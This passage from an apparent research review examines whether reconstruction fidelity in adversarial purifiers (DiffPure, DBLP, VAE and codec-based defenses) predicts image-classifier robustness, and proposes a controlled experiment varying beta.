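The most faithful purifier is also the most accurate under attack, but a larger difference in PSNR doesn't always come with a larger difference in accuracy. DiffPure and OSCP have almost the same PSNR, yet their accuracy under attack differs by 31 points. DBLP's PSNR is 1.9 dB higher than OSCP's, but its accuracy under attack is only 1.7 points higher.

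The attacks probably weren't equally strong. In another of Huang and colleagues' tests, DiffPure scored 53.8% at 8/255, higher than its 42.88% at half that budget. DBLP's attacked accuracy is only 2.6 points below its clean accuracy. Defense-VAE lost a similarly small amount of accuracy under a classifier-only attack, then failed almost completely when the attack included the purifier. The high scores for DBLP and OSCP may also come from attacks that left out the purifier. If so, they wouldn't be evidence that fidelity protects against a full-pipeline attack.

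The quality scores also suggest that DBLP leaves much of the perturbation in place. Its output is slightly closer to the attacked image (26.17 dB PSNR) than to the clean one (26.03 dB). If the attack changed every pixel value by the full 4/255 and DBLP's other errors are unrelated to the perturbation, about two thirds of the perturbation remains. This estimate is rough because the PSNR values are averages over many images. If it is right, most of DBLP's accuracy under attack comes from making the perturbation harmless to the classifier, and a new attack on the full pipeline might make it harmful again.

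In DBLP's ablation, fidelity and robustness improved together. Without the edge map, accuracy under attack was 74.2% and LPIPS was 0.1386. A simple edge map gave 74.8% and 0.1172, and DBLP's own map, which combines edges found at several scales, gave 75.6% and 0.1012. The accuracy gain of 1.4 points is small and might come from higher clean accuracy, which the ablation doesn't report. DBLP also computes the edges from the attacked image, so an attacker could try to alter them.

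### Experiments that vary fidelity

Comparing finished purifiers can't isolate the effect of fidelity, because they differ in many other ways. A better test changes one setting and measures clean and robust accuracy at each value. The table lists the experiments closest to this.

| Setting varied | Study | Outcome measured | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism and distortion of VAE-like codecs | Räber and colleagues | Classification accuracy | Full pipeline |
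| Search radius of a purifier without a VAE | Hoang and colleagues | Classification accuracy | Full pipeline, with identity BPDA |
| Stride of a patch VAE | Luo and Pfister | Classification accuracy | Classifier only |
| KL target | Yu and colleagues | Accuracy after training on purified images | Fixed perturbations of training data |
| β | Kuzina and colleagues | Changes in codes and reconstructions | Attack on the code |
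| Limits on the slopes of encoder and decoder | Barrett and colleagues | Margin and reconstruction quality | Attack on the reconstruction |

Only two of the six used full-pipeline attacks on a classifier, and only Räber and colleagues' codecs resemble a VAE. No published experiment seems to vary β or the code size in a VAE purifier and report both clean accuracy and accuracy under a full-pipeline attack. The claim that fidelity and robustness trade off in these purifiers therefore rests on theory and weaker tests.

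Räber and colleagues found that their codecs resisted attacks best at an intermediate distortion. They explain that too little distortion lets the perturbation survive, while too much removes the content that identifies the class. They found no such optimum for realism, so the effect of better reconstruction on robustness depends on whether "better" means lower distortion or greater realism.

The benefit of realism also appeared with codecs trained separately. Under the strongest attack at 4/255, a ResNet-50 scored 0.98% with Hyperprior, a codec trained for low distortion, and 11.83% with HiFiC, its realistic counterpart. But ELIC, another codec without a realism objective, scored 16.43% at the same budget. At 8/255, HiFiC scored higher than ELIC, 6.65% to 4.98%. Other differences between codecs therefore matter too.

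Yuezhang and Wei found no such consistent relationship for diffusion purifiers. Purification reduced the FID between attacked and clean images, so the images became more realistic as a group, but methods and noise levels with lower FID were not reliably more robust. Räber and colleagues varied realism within a single network, which makes their comparison better controlled, although the gains they measured depend on how strong their attacks were.

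They also tried an attack that maximises the squared error between the attacked image and its reconstruction, without using the classifier. It was less effective than their best attacks on the label, so making a purifier reconstruct an image badly is a poor way to fool the classifier. Reducing reconstruction error is an equally indirect way to defend it. A more informative experiment would involve training the same VAE at several values of β and retraining the classifier on each set of reconstructions, so that unfamiliar blur doesn't limit its accuracy. Each full pipeline would then be attacked until more steps stopped reducing accuracy.
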